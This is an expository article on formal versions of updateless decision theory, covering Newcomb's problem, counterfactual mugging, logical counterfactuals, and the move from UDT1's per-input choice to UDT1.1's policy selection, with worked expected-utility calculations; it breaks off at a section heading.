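# Formal versions of updateless decision theory: UDT1, UDT1.1, proof-based and modal UDT, UDT2 and later sketches

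## Background: choosing an action, choosing a policy and declining to update

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's choices should depend on its beliefs and preferences. Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a family of rules for choosing under uncertainty. An agent that follows one of these rules works out which choice looked best before any information came in, and sticks to it even where the information seems to count against it. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory*, an August 2009 post on the discussion site LessWrong, gave the first version, and Dai and others have since written several more. All of them differ from evidential and causal decision theory, the two theories that philosophers most often defend.

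### Expected utility

The orthodox rule, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), is to prefer the option with the greatest expected value by the agent's own lights. A utility function U assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. If the agent has observed x and is considering action a, the expected utility of a is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes o, each weighted by its probability:

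EU(a) = Σ P(o if a; x) × U(o)

The awkward word in this formula is "if". Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, treat the rival theories as different readings of it. For an evidential decision theorist it is an ordinary conditional probability: how likely is o, given that the agent sees x and does a? Evidential decision theory (EDT) therefore selects the action a that maximises

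E[ U | Obs = x, Act = a ]

where E stands for the expected value. Causal decision theory (CDT) replaces the second condition with an intervention, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as "do". To evaluate do(Act = a), the agent sets its action to a, recomputes everything that the action causes, and leaves the rest of its model alone. The observation stays as a condition:

E[ U | do(Act = a), Obs = x ]

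Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with an agent who can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. On the conditional reading, if we learn that she took the $1, we may suspect that she had a good reason, perhaps a stranger nearby who buys $1 bills for $1,000. On the causal reading, she would simply have been $99 poorer had she taken the $1.

### Newcomb's problem

The two formulas agree in most everyday cases, but they give different answers in a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. One box holds $1,000, and a second, closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor with an excellent record has already put the million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

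Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, and count dollars as utility. An EDT agent values taking one box at 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and taking both at 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so it takes one. A CDT agent recognizes that its action cannot change what is already in the box. If the box is full with probability p, the agent values taking one box at p × $1,000,000 and taking both at $1,000 more, whatever p is, so it takes both. The predictor can follow this reasoning too, so the agent usually leaves with $1,000.

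Nozick's restatement of the puzzle, in Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), counts the first 148 letters from readers of *Scientific American*, of which 89 favoured taking one box and 37 favoured taking both. Many of the one-boxers thought the matter trivial because, by their calculation, taking one box has the higher expected payoff if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Nozick disagreed and gave a good counterexample. A man may have inherited a gene that kills in middle age and also inclines its carriers to scholarship. He would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he picks baseball because an academic career would be evidence that he has the gene. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild" because the choice changes the man's estimate of his chances without changing the chances themselves.

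Someone who wants to take one box and still become an academic has to say how a predictor differs from a gene. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a predictor works from a model of the agent's reasoning, so its prediction depends on what that reasoning concludes, whereas a gene involves no such model. This is plausible, but neither formula above can express the difference.

### Counterfactual mugging

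In Newcomb's problem, the agent learns nothing about the closed box before it chooses. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, a LessWrong post from March 2009, describes a problem that arises because the agent learns the result of a coin toss before choosing. Omega, a perfectly honest being that reliably predicts people, has tossed a fair coin that came up tails, and it asks you for $100. Omega adds that on heads it would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. You had never heard of this arrangement before, and you will not meet Omega again.

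Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. After the toss, EDT and CDT agents both condition on the observation "tails", which reduces the probability of heads to zero and removes the $10,000 from the calculation. Paying is then worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0, so both agents refuse.

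Yet either agent would have wanted to commit itself to paying if it had heard of the game in time. Nesov suggests a contract with a third party under which you lose $1,000 if you fail to pay Omega. An agent that maximises expected utility would sign it, provided that it could do so before Omega's prediction. The agent's preferences over money do not change, but updating on the result of the coin toss makes its later choice conflict with its earlier plan.

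Readers of *Counterfactual Mugging* disagreed about whether to pay, and their comments contain most of the arguments that have circulated since. One objected that a precommitment has to come before the toss, whereas Omega asks for money after it. By then the person knows how the coin landed, and a rational agent is supposed to use what it knows. Another commenter, who worked on self-modifying decision systems, replied that any such system that refuses in cases like this one will rewrite itself into one that pays. That is a strong reason to build agents that pay, but it gives a weaker reason to pay to someone who never had the chance to commit and already sees that the coin landed tails. Judging the act from that later position involves no error in calculation, but UDT by construction judges it from the position before the toss.

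Another objection adds a second being, "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would have refused Omega. If the chance of meeting No-mega is p and the chance of meeting Omega is 1 − p, a disposition to pay is better only when $4,950 × (1 − p) exceeds $10,000 × p, that is, when p is below about 0.33. Defenders of paying answered that the puzzle stipulates Omega and gives no reason to expect its opposite. That seems right for the puzzle as stated, but the example shows how much an updateless agent depends on its prior, the probabilities it held before observing anything, because it never updates them.

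The underlying idea predates 2009. In 2007, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran reported that Josh von Korff, a physics student at Berkeley, proposed planning all one's future decisions to maximise expected utility as calculated now, and then keeping to the plan.

### Three separate choices for the theorist

Several changes to the EDT and CDT formulas are possible, and it is easy to run them together.

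One distinction concerns what the agent chooses. An action is a response to the observation at hand, while a policy is a complete map from observations to actions. With n possible observations and m actions there are m^n policies, so two of each give four. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses the term "policy selection" for comparing whole maps and then looking up the entry for what the agent has seen. The paper's example is a blackmailer who can read an agent's source code and will release a computer virus only if fairly sure of payment. Once the virus is out, paying $100 million is better than losing $150 million, so a CDT agent pays, which is why it gets blackmailed. An agent that compares policies sees that "never pay" prevents the virus from being released. An agent can also choose which program to become. This settles its policy and also how much it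 computes and when, which matters when others are trying to predict it.

Whether to condition on the observation is a separate choice. An agent could condition on tails and then compare whole policies. The entry for heads would carry no weight, so the agent would keep its $100. An agent could also keep its prior but choose only one output, for the input it has received, as Dai's first version does.

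An agent's choice also depends on how it interprets "if I did this". Suppose a CDT agent drops the observation from its formula but still evaluates each option by intervening on its physical act. In counterfactual mugging, let q be the probability that Omega has predicted payment. Handing over the money on tails does not cause Omega's prediction, so the agent uses the same q for both options. Paying is worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × q × $10,000 and refusing is worth 0.5 × q × $10,000, so refusing is better by $50. Declining to update is therefore not sufficient, and the agent must also treat the prediction as varying with its choice. Soares and Fallenstein reach the same conclusion by showing that an updateless variant of CDT still pays a blackmailer who obtained the agent's original code before the agent had any opportunity to commit.

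### The agent as a program inside a program

Dai describes the agent as a program to explain how a prediction can vary with a choice that does not cause it. The program has source code S, takes an input string X containing all the agent's memories and sensory data, and returns an output string Y. In this description, the physical universe is a larger program that runs S as a subroutine. Later writers usually call the larger program the world program.

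Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor can be written as a short world program. It runs S once to determine whether the closed box is filled and again to determine which boxes the agent takes. Both runs have the same code and input, so they return the same output. If S returns "one box", the world program ends with $1,000,000, and if S returns "two boxes", it ends with $1,000. Neither run causes the other. Their outputs match for the same reason that two working calculators give the same answer to the same sum.

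This picture creates a problem of its own. S is deterministic, so its output on a given input is a mathematical fact, just as 6288 + 1048 = 7336 is. If S returns "one box", then "S returns two boxes" is a mathematical falsehood, true in no possible world. Yet an agent weighing its options must ask what would happen if S returned each of them, so it has to suppose a logical falsehood for every option except the one it ends up taking. Philosophers call such suppositions counterpossible; the usual term in the UDT literature is logical counterfactual.

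Conditional probabilities do not help here, because they are undefined when the condition has probability zero. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a sufficiently accurate description of a deterministic world gives probability zero to every action the agent will not take. An agent that has not yet worked out its own output can still assign the alternatives positive probability, but this is logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about things that already follow from what one knows. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent it because the theory assumes that all such consequences are known. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that their own theory needs counterpossible reasoning, and they call the lack of a satisfactory account of it the theory's main drawback relative to CDT. They regard the difficulty as technical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if some conjecture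 were false. Most of the formal versions of UDT are attempts to turn that skill into a definition.

### Formal systems and proofs

Some of those attempts use proofs. A formal system consists of a precise language, a list of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving one statement from others. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule. A computer can therefore check a proof, and can search for one by trying every list in turn. The usual example of a formal system is Peano arithmetic, a set of axioms for the whole numbers whose language can express claims about what programs return.

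A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound system is consistent, but a consistent system can prove falsehoods. For example, a theorem of Kurt Gödel's implies that Peano arithmetic remains consistent when the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" is added to it.

Proof by itself does not give logical counterfactuals a sensible meaning. If S halts and returns "one box", Peano arithmetic can prove this by tracing the computation, and can therefore prove that S does not return "two boxes". In classical logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. The system therefore also proves both "if S returns two boxes, the agent receives a billion dollars" and "if S returns two boxes, the agent receives nothing". An agent that uses such sentences to predict the results of its actions needs some safeguard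 against being misled by them.

### Timeless decision theory in mid-2009

When Dai wrote his post, LessWrong readers were already discussing Eliezer Yudkowsky's "timeless decision theory" (TDT). Yudkowsky, the site's founder, had said that it handled Newcomb's problem, but he had not written it up. Dai gave this as his reason for posting, since he saw "little hope" of publication any time soon. Within a week Yudkowsky responded with a summary, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, and a full paper, *Timeless Decision Theory*, followed in 2010.

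The summary starts with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both multiplying 123 by 456. Someone who knows the exact initial state of each machine and then hears that the Martian display shows 56,088 would conclude that the other shows it too. The usual rules for causal graphs don't allow this inference, because they treat any remaining uncertainty about the two displays as unrelated. Yudkowsky inferred that the graph needs an extra node for the unknown result of the computation, with both displays depending on it. A TDT agent's model includes such a node for its own decision computation, and the agent intervenes on that node, whereas a CDT agent intervenes on its physical act. In Newcomb's problem the prediction and the act both depend on the node, so the TDT agent takes one box. Nozick's gene does not depend on it, so the man can go to graduate school.

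Yudkowsky thought that this solved 95% of the Newcomb-like problems he had seen in the literature. He also listed gaps, including how to draw the graph when one computation reasons about another without simulating it. Counterfactual mugging was another gap. TDT changes how an agent evaluates counterfactuals, but the agent still updates on its observations, so when Omega asks for the $100, it knows that it can't get the $10,000. Yudkowsky believed that paying was right but had no general theory that implied it, though he said in his summary that Nesov and Dai might have found one.

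## 2009: UDT1 chooses the best output for each input

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm can read its own source code S, but it can't choose its output for an input X by running S, because the aim is to work out what S should be. Dai therefore asks what follows if S, given X, returns the string Y instead of the string Z. The rule he built on this question later became known as UDT1, to distinguish it from UDT1.1, his 2010 revision.

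### Computational and logical consequences

Suppose a program P calls S with input X. What P does next may depend on whether S returns Y or Z, and someone who knows P's code can trace the difference step by step. Dai calls the results of returning Y the computational consequences of Y. An agent that cares how P runs can return the output whose consequences it prefers most.

A program can also depend on S without containing it. In Dai's example, a program P′ calls a different subroutine, S′, which always gives the same output as S for the same input. For instance, S might add up the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time, while S′ computes n(n + 1)/2. If S returns Y on X, so does S′, so the choice of output affects P′ as well. Dai calls effects of this wider kind logical consequences. The dependence may be partial, as when S′ returns only the first bit of S's output or agrees with S on only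 some inputs. Newcomb-like problems need this wider notion of dependence because a predictor may reason about the agent without running an exact copy of its code.

It is often hard to tell whether such a relation holds, and the comments on Dai's post debate one case at length. Two people each design an AI, and the AIs play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma without seeing each other's code. In this game each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Dai at first held that the two designers decide independently, so each should build an AI that defects. Yudkowsky replied that Dai was already assuming a correlation, because his confidence that others would defect relied on different designers reasoning in similar ways.

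The better choice depends on how closely the two AIs' choices are correlated. With typical payoffs, each AI gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other AI gets 0. If the other AI cooperates with probability p when this one cooperates, and with probability q when this one defects, cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth 1 + 4q. Cooperating is therefore better under perfect correlation (p = 1, q = 0), where it is worth 3 and defecting is worth 1, but defecting is always better when there is no correlation (p = q). Neither Dai nor Yudkowsky had a method for calculating p and q.

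### The algorithm step by step

The designer gives S two things in advance. One is a list of world programs ⟨P1, P2, P3, …⟩ that the agent cares about. The other is a utility function U. An execution history Ei is a complete record of how program Pi runs, and U assigns a number to each list ⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩ that contains one history for every program. When S receives an input X, it does the following:

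1. It takes each possible output string Y in turn.
2. It looks inside the world programs and uses its "mathematical intuition" to form a probability distribution over lists of execution histories, on the supposition that it returns Y.
3. It multiplies the probability of each list by the utility of that list and adds up the products, which gives the expected utility of Y.
4. It returns the output Y* with the highest expected utility.

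Dai presents this as a brute-force search for simplicity and expects a practical system to find Y* in some cleverer way.

The list contains many programs because the agent does not know which of them corresponds to its universe. In the ordinary case, what the agent wants to happen in one program does not depend on what happens in another. Its preferences then reduce to a weight wi for each program, which acts as a prior probability, and a separate utility function ui for that program's histories:

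U(E1, E2, …) = w1 × u1(E1) + w2 × u2(E2) + …

Dai's general form also covers preferences that do not split up like this. For example, an agent might want a certain book to exist in at least one of the worlds and not care which. In either case, the designer fixes U before the agent observes anything, and no input changes U or the prior weights it contains.

### McAllister's notation

In 2011 Tyrrell McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the rule as a formula:

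EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

Here X is the input the algorithm has received, and Y is one of the outputs it could return. E stands for a sequence ⟨E1, E2, …⟩ of execution histories, and the sum runs over all such sequences that are possible as far as the algorithm or its writers know. U(E) is the utility of the sequence. M, the mathematical intuition module, returns the probability that every world program Pi would have the history Ei if the algorithm returned Y on X. For any fixed X and Y, these probabilities add up to 1. EU_X(Y) is the expected utility of returning Y on X, and the algorithm returns an output that maximizes it.

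The argument X specifies which of S's outputs M is evaluating. This differs from ordinary conditioning on an observation, because "S returns Y when it receives X" can be true in a world where S never receives X, just as "this calculator shows 12 when you enter 5 + 7" can be true of a calculator in a drawer. M's calculation assumes only the claim about what S returns. An updating agent would also assume that X occurred in its own world, and would discard the worlds in which it didn't.

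Dai generally assumes that the module can read the full source code of every world program, but McAllister observes that the formalism does not require this. The algorithm needs only the module's probabilities. UDT1 specifies exactly what the agent does with these values of M, but not what they are or how the module arrives at them.

### Counterfactual mugging in numbers

Dai models counterfactual mugging as a short program that takes the coin toss result as its argument. The version below follows Nesov's puzzle, in which Omega asks for money on tails. Dai's code swaps heads and tails.

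```
P(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin = tails and S("tails") = "pay":
        balance = balance − 100
    if coin = heads and Predict(S, "tails") = "pay":
        balance = balance + 10,000
```

The agent's utility is the average of the final balances in P(tails) and P(heads). Omega approaches the agent after the coin lands tails, so S receives the input "tails" and compares its two possible outputs.

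If the predictor is perfect, paying leaves a balance of 0 in the tails run and 10,100 in the heads run. Refusing leaves 100 in both.

Pay: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10,100 = 5,050

Refuse: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 100

S therefore pays. Although S has received "tails", the heads run still has a weight of 0.5, because no step of the algorithm changes that weight.

Dai leaves the body of the prediction function blank, and the module has to estimate how accurate it is. Let p be the probability that the function returns "pay" if S pays, and let q be the probability that it returns "pay" if S refuses. Then:

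Pay: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (100 + 10,000p) = 50 + 5,000p

Refuse: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (100 + 10,000q) = 100 + 5,000q

Paying is better when p − q is greater than 0.01, because the prize is a hundred times the payment. A predictor that recognises payers 52% of the time and mistakes refusers for payers 48% of the time is hardly better than a guess, but even then paying is worth 2,650 and refusing 2,500.

The result depends on the module treating the prediction as varying with S's output. If it treated the prediction as fixed, p would equal q and refusing would come out ahead by 50, as it does for a causal agent that doesn't update.

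### The effect of updating without an updating step

An agent that never changed its behaviour in response to evidence would be useless, so Dai had to show that UDT1 can learn from what it sees. It can, partly because most of the world programs usually make no difference to the comparison.

If the agent's utility is a weighted sum over programs, a program adds the same amount to EU_X(Y) for every Y when it never calls S with X and its run is logically independent of what S returns on X. This doesn't change which Y scores highest, so S can ignore the program. A Bayesian would instead set the program's probability to zero and rescale the rest to add up to 1. Rescaling doesn't change the ranking either, so both procedures lead to the same choice.

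UDT1 and a Bayesian can choose differently when a program that the Bayesian discards still depends on the agent's output. In counterfactual mugging, the agent isn't asked for money in the heads run, but that run contains a prediction of what S returns on "tails". A Bayesian who has seen tails discards the heads run and so leaves the $10,000 out of its calculation. UDT1 includes the run because the agent's balance there depends on what S returns on "tails".

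Dai illustrates the ordinary case with an urn of five red balls and five white ones. The world program draws the balls one at a time without replacement. Before each draw, it calls S with the list of colours so far, and S returns a probability y that the next ball is red. The program then adds log₂ y to the agent's score if the ball is red and log₂(1 − y) if it is white. The score is never above zero, and confident mistakes lower it sharply. The agent tries to maximise its average score over the 10! possible orders of the ten balls.

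Suppose that S receives the history "red". In half of the orders the first ball is white, so those runs never call S with this input and drop out. In the other half, the second ball is red in 4/9 of the runs and white in 5/9. The part of the average score that depends on y is therefore proportional to

4 × log₂ y + 5 × log₂(1 − y)

which is highest at y = 4/9. A Bayesian who watched one red ball leave the urn would give the same answer, because four of the nine remaining balls are red. The UDT1 agent reaches it by looking at the runs in which its answer matters, and the weights of the runs stay as they were.

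The sample run in Dai's post starts with predictions of 0.5, 0.444 and 0.375 as the first two balls come out red, and ends with a score of about −7.98. Every order of colours gives the same score. There are 252 possible orders, all equally likely, so the probabilities the agent assigns to the ten colours drawn always multiply to 1/252. An agent that ignored its input would do best to answer 0.5 each time, for a score of −10.

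Dai adds that S could approximate the right predictions by generating random functions from histories to predictions and keeping the one with the best average score. This method compares whole policies, whereas the UDT1 formula compares outputs for a single input. The difference doesn't matter here because each prediction adds a separate term to the score. When the best output for one input depends on what S returns for another, UDT1 also relies on the module's guess about the other output, a weakness that UDT1.1 addresses.

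In a comment on the post, Yudkowsky described an implication of the theory that he found startling. He imagined a coin toss. On tails, one copy of a person wakes in a red room. On heads, one copy wakes in a red room and a googolplex of copies wake in green rooms. Someone who wakes in a red room and treats herself as a randomly chosen copy would be almost certain of tails, because on heads she would almost surely have seen green. A UDT1 agent behaves as if the chance of tails were 50%. There is one call to S with the input "red" whether the coin lands heads or tails, so a bet that gains a on tails and loses b on heads is worth 0.5a − 0.5b, and the agent accepts it when a is greater than b.

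A Bayesian can reach the same odds with a rule that favours hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers they contain. But UDT1 has no step that computes the agent's probability of being in one run or the other, and Yudkowsky did not know how to interpret its behaviour in terms of belief. He called it "a huge bullet to bite even by my standards", but thought Dai might have solved a problem that his own theory could not handle. Dai credited Nesov with the idea of not updating, and claimed only to have formulated it more clearly.

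### Where the world program comes from

In February 2010, Gary Drescher's *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* described a case that separates UDT1 from Yudkowsky's theory. It is a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, so the agent can see the $1,000,000 before it chooses. Let D be the statement that the agent would take only the large box on seeing the money there, and let E be the statement that a certain remote digit of pi is zero. The predictor computes whether each statement is true and puts the money in the large box if exactly one of them is. The agent cannot compute the digit and gives E a probability of 0.1, but it badly wants E to be true.

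An agent that sees the money knows that exactly one of the statements is true. It can infer that if it takes both boxes, D is false and so E must be true. Under Yudkowsky's definition of logical dependence at the time, a TDT agent would then mistakenly treat the digit of pi as a result of its choice and take both boxes to get the digit it wants.

Dai worked out UDT1's answer in the discussion that followed, with a bonus of a billion dollars to represent the agent's wish about pi. S does not treat the sight of the money as evidence, so E has a probability of 0.1 whichever output S considers. The bonus is worth $100 million on average for both options and cancels out. If the agent finds the large box empty, it takes both boxes and gets $1,000. The rest of the comparison is:

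One box on seeing the money: 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 900,100

Both boxes on seeing the money: 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

Drescher agreed with the answer and called the method elegant, but he doubted that the method justified it. In Dai's world program, the predictor and the agent's choice both call S. Someone could instead write a program in which the predictor calls a separate subroutine, S1, that in fact returns the same output as S. The physical events would be identical. But in this program a change in S's output would not change the prediction, so the agent would take both boxes. Whoever writes the world program seems to decide in advance what depends on the choice, although the theory is supposed to work that out.

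Another commenter replied that if two programs respond differently to S's output, the original problem must have been underspecified. Drescher answered that the physical set-up was fully specified. The programs differed only in what would have happened if S had returned something else, and supplying that information is the main task of a decision theory. This seems right, since causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about Newcomb's problem even when they agree on every physical detail.

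Dai himself replied that S in the world program is a constant, the agent's own code, and that a real agent would not receive a world program from a modeller. Instead, its designer would have it care about all possible world programs. Its input would contain all its memories, including whatever Omega had told it about the problem, and it would look for the programs that call S with exactly that input. These would include a few odd programs, such as those in which particles happen to form a brain with the same memories, but Dai presumed that they would have very low weights.

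This explains how the agent could find its world program and removes the modeller's freedom to choose one. But it answers only part of Drescher's objection. If the predictor's code is not literally S, the intuition module must still determine whether the prediction would change along with S's output, and UDT1 has no rule for doing so.

### What Dai left undefined

Dai told Yudkowsky that the proposal "has huge gaps that need to be filled", and he identified several in his post.

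People have preferences about things in the physical world, such as health and friendship, but U is a function of the execution histories of programs. Someone has to translate those preferences into U. If the translation is faithful, an output that is best according to U should also be best for the world, but Dai had no method for making or checking the translation. The task grows with the list of programs, and Dai suggested making the default list as wide as possible, following the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists physically. The agent would then need preferences over all of mathematics. When a reader asked why he took this on before the theory worked in simple, finite worlds, Dai answered that he wanted people to see how much work remained.

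Dai was also unsure whether an agent should maximise expected utility when its uncertainty is mathematical. All but one of the outputs that S treats as possible for a predictor's code are logically impossible, and it isn't obvious that an agent should average over impossibilities as it does over the results of a coin toss. He called the use of expected utility here a "temporary placeholder".

The intuition module is the largest gap, because every calculation above takes its probabilities from it. One might hope to specify the module by its accuracy, and accept any module that gives little probability to false statements. A commenter on Vladimir Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, a post from August 2010, showed that this is not enough. Consider a world program that yields 1,000 if the agent returns 1 and yields 5 if it returns anything else. The agent can return 1 or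 2. Suppose that its module gives 99% probability to each of these statements:

- If the agent returns 1, the world yields 1.
- If the agent returns 2, the world yields 5.

The agent compares 1 with 5 and returns 2. The statement about returning 2 is then true because the world yields 5, and the statement about returning 1 is true because its premise is false. The module has put nearly all its probability on true statements, but the agent gets 995 less than it would have by returning 1.

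McAllister's definition formally avoids the problem because it defines M by what would happen if the algorithm returned Y, and in this sense the world would yield 1,000 if the agent returned 1. But testing the module's accuracy cannot reveal the error, because the agent returns only one output and the module's claims about the others can never be compared with what happens. Another participant, who had discussed the module with Dai, concluded that the idea could not work without assuming far more good behaviour from the module than human mathematical intuition shows. Slepnev's post replaces the module with a search for proofs, which can use only conditionals that follow from the axioms, though such agents were later found to have trouble with valid but misleading "spurious" proofs.

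## 2010: UDT1.1 chooses a whole map from inputs to outputs

In his examples of UDT1, Dai often described the agent as finding the best function from inputs to outputs and then returning that function's value for the input it received. But under his definition, a UDT1 agent that receives X compares only the outputs it could return on X. Dai had assumed that the best function would emerge from these separate comparisons, because each instance of the agent takes account of its logical correlations with the others. In February 2010 he found a case in which it doesn't. According to LessWrong's wiki article *Updateless Decision Theory*, he described the problem and a fix on 19 February in a post called "Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy". He named the revised rule UDT1.1.

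### Two numbered copies

Omega tells you that you have just been copied and that the copies have different numbers, 1 and 2. Your number is 1. Each copy must choose option A or option B without talking to the other. If they choose differently, each gets $10, and if they choose the same, neither gets anything. Dai repeats the example in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, a 2019 reposting of some of his old mailing-list messages. With two inputs and two outputs, there are four policies:

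| Policy | Output on input 1 | Output on input 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | A | A | $0 |
| f2 | B | B | $0 |
| f3 | A | B | $10 |
| f4 | B | A | $10 |

A UDT1 agent never compares these rows. Copy 1 evaluates what would follow if S returned A on input 1, which depends on what S would then return on input 2. Suppose the intuition module predicts that copy 2 would also return A and, by symmetry, that copy 2 would return B if copy 1 did. Both outputs then look worthless, and if the copies break the tie in the same way, they get nothing.

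Suppose instead that the module concludes that the copies would return opposite letters. Each copy then expects $10 from either output, so copy 1 is indifferent and might as well return A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also returns A, so neither copy gets anything.

Probabilities don't help as long as the module treats the copies alike. Let q be the probability each copy assigns to the other returning A, regardless of its own choice. Returning A is then worth $10 × (1 − q), and returning B is worth $10 × q. Both copies return A if q is below 1/2 and B if q is above 1/2. At exactly 1/2, both are indifferent and break the tie by the same rule, so they still return the same letter. If each copy could toss a coin, it would get $5 on average, but the copies' different input numbers make a guaranteed $10 possible.

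Some of Dai's readers saw no difficulty here. One matched A with 1 and B with 2, guessed that his copy would find the same matching natural, and chose A. Dai replied that he was asking whether an algorithm could find the right answer by considering logical correlations alone, not what the right answer was. The reader's method doesn't rely on correlations alone, because a matching of numbers to letters is already a policy.

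Nesov later questioned the appeal to symmetry. He argued that a module might reach different conclusions about inputs 1 and 2, because the inputs are different and S in fact returns only one letter on each. Dai answered that something in the algorithm would then have to treat the two inputs differently, and he could find nothing in UDT1 that did.

### The revised formula

A UDT1.1 agent puts its input aside at first. It goes through all the input-output maps that it could implement, works out what would follow from each, and picks the best. Only then does it look up the output for the input it received. McAllister writes the expected utility of a map f as

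EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

E and U are the same as in UDT1, but the designer also supplies a set I of maps that the agent might, for all it knows, be implementing. The agent finds the map f\* in I with the highest expected utility and returns f\*(X) on input X. Since f\* doesn't depend on X, an agent that remembers f\* never has to recalculate it.

The mathematical intuition module takes different arguments:

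- In UDT1, M(X, Y, E) is the probability of the histories E if the algorithm returned the output Y on the input X.
- In UDT1.1, M(f, E) is the probability of the histories E if the algorithm implemented the whole map f.

For any fixed f, the values of M(f, E) add up to 1. The important difference from UDT1 is that the module now assumes S's output on every input, so it estimates only how the rest of the world would respond. In UDT1, it assumes S's output on just one input and has to estimate what S returns on all the others.

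For the numbered copies, each map leads to exactly one history. The two payments total 0 under f1 and f2, and 20 under f3 and f4. The agent is indifferent between f3 and f4, so suppose it picks the first, f3. Copy 1 computes f3(1) and returns A. Copy 2 runs the same code, also picks f3, and returns B.

The copies face a tie under both UDT1 and UDT1.1, and they break it the same way. Under UDT1 the tie is between letters, so both copies return the same letter. Under UDT1.1 it is between maps, and two copies that pick the same map can still return different letters when their inputs differ.

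UDT1 and UDT1.1 agree on many earlier examples. In counterfactual mugging, Omega's request is the only input on which the agent has a choice, so choosing the best output is equivalent to choosing the best map. The two theories also agree in Dai's urn example, where each prediction adds a separate term to the score.

### Choosing between $10 and $20

The wiki article gives an example without a tie. An experimenter tosses a coin, shows the agent the result, and asks it to choose between $10 and $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ.

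Suppose a UDT1 agent sees heads. It needs an estimate of what it would have said on tails. Let q be the probability, according to its module, that its counterpart chooses $10, and suppose for now that this doesn't vary with its own choice. Then:

Choose $10: 10 × q

Choose $20: 20 × (1 − q)

Choosing $10 is better when 10q > 20 − 20q, which means q > 2/3. A UDT1 agent with q = 0.8 values $10 at 8 and $20 at 4, so it asks for $10. If its module makes the same estimate when the coin lands tails, it asks for $10 then too. The pessimistic estimate is then correct, and no observation could show that the agent lost anything by making it.

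A UDT1.1 agent assigns a value of 10 to choosing $10 on both results, 20 to choosing $20 on both, and 0 to either policy that chooses different amounts. It therefore always asks for $20, without estimating its counterpart's behaviour.

A UDT1 agent can also get the $20 if its module assigns a high enough correlation between the two answers. Let p be the probability that the counterpart says $10 if the agent does, and let r be the probability that the counterpart says $20 if the agent does. Asking for $20 has an expected value of 20r and asking for $10 has an expected value of 10p, so $20 is better whenever r is more than half of p. If the module assigns probability 1 to agreement, then p = r = 1 and the agent asks for $20. The same belief hurts the numbered copies, which need to choose differently, because it makes every option look worthless to them.

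### Local and global optima

Both examples are games between instances of one agent that share a utility function. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. In the coin example, it is an equilibrium for both instances to choose $20. It is also an equilibrium for both to choose $10, because an instance that switched to $20 alone would get nothing. So the players can settle on one outcome when they would all prefer another, even though they have no conflict of interest.

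Jessica Taylor proved a general version of this in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016). She considered an agent that passes through a series of states, makes an observation in each, and acts only on its current observation. The agent knows how its world works but may not know which state it is in. A policy is locally optimal if, for each observation, every action the policy sometimes takes is best when the rest of the policy stays fixed. To average over the states that produce the same observation, the agent weights each state by the number of times it expects to visit it.

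Taylor showed that a policy with the highest overall expected utility must be locally optimal. Suppose that on some observation a policy sometimes takes action b, although action a is better by the weighted average. Taking a slightly more often and b slightly less often would then raise the policy's overall expected utility, so the policy was not the best one. A locally optimal policy may still not be the best, for the same reason that an equilibrium of a cooperative game can be a bad one.

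UDT1 does better than this local test in one respect. Suppose a driver comes to two identical junctions in turn, and at the second can't remember whether she has passed the first. Leaving the road at the first junction is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2. "Always leave" is locally optimal because if she changed her action at the first junction alone, she would leave at the second and get 0. But "always drive on" is worth 2. A UDT1 agent finds this better policy because both junctions give S the same input, so one output determines her action at both. UDT1 may fail to coordinate only runs with different inputs.

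Abram Demski writes in his June 2019 post *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* that the advantage of UDT1.1 is that the agent "can hunt stag with itself". In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who doubts that the other will help goes after a hare, even though both would rather share a stag. If both hunters are instances of the same program, UDT1.1 removes this doubt by choosing for both at once.

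### Selecting an equilibrium or making it reachable

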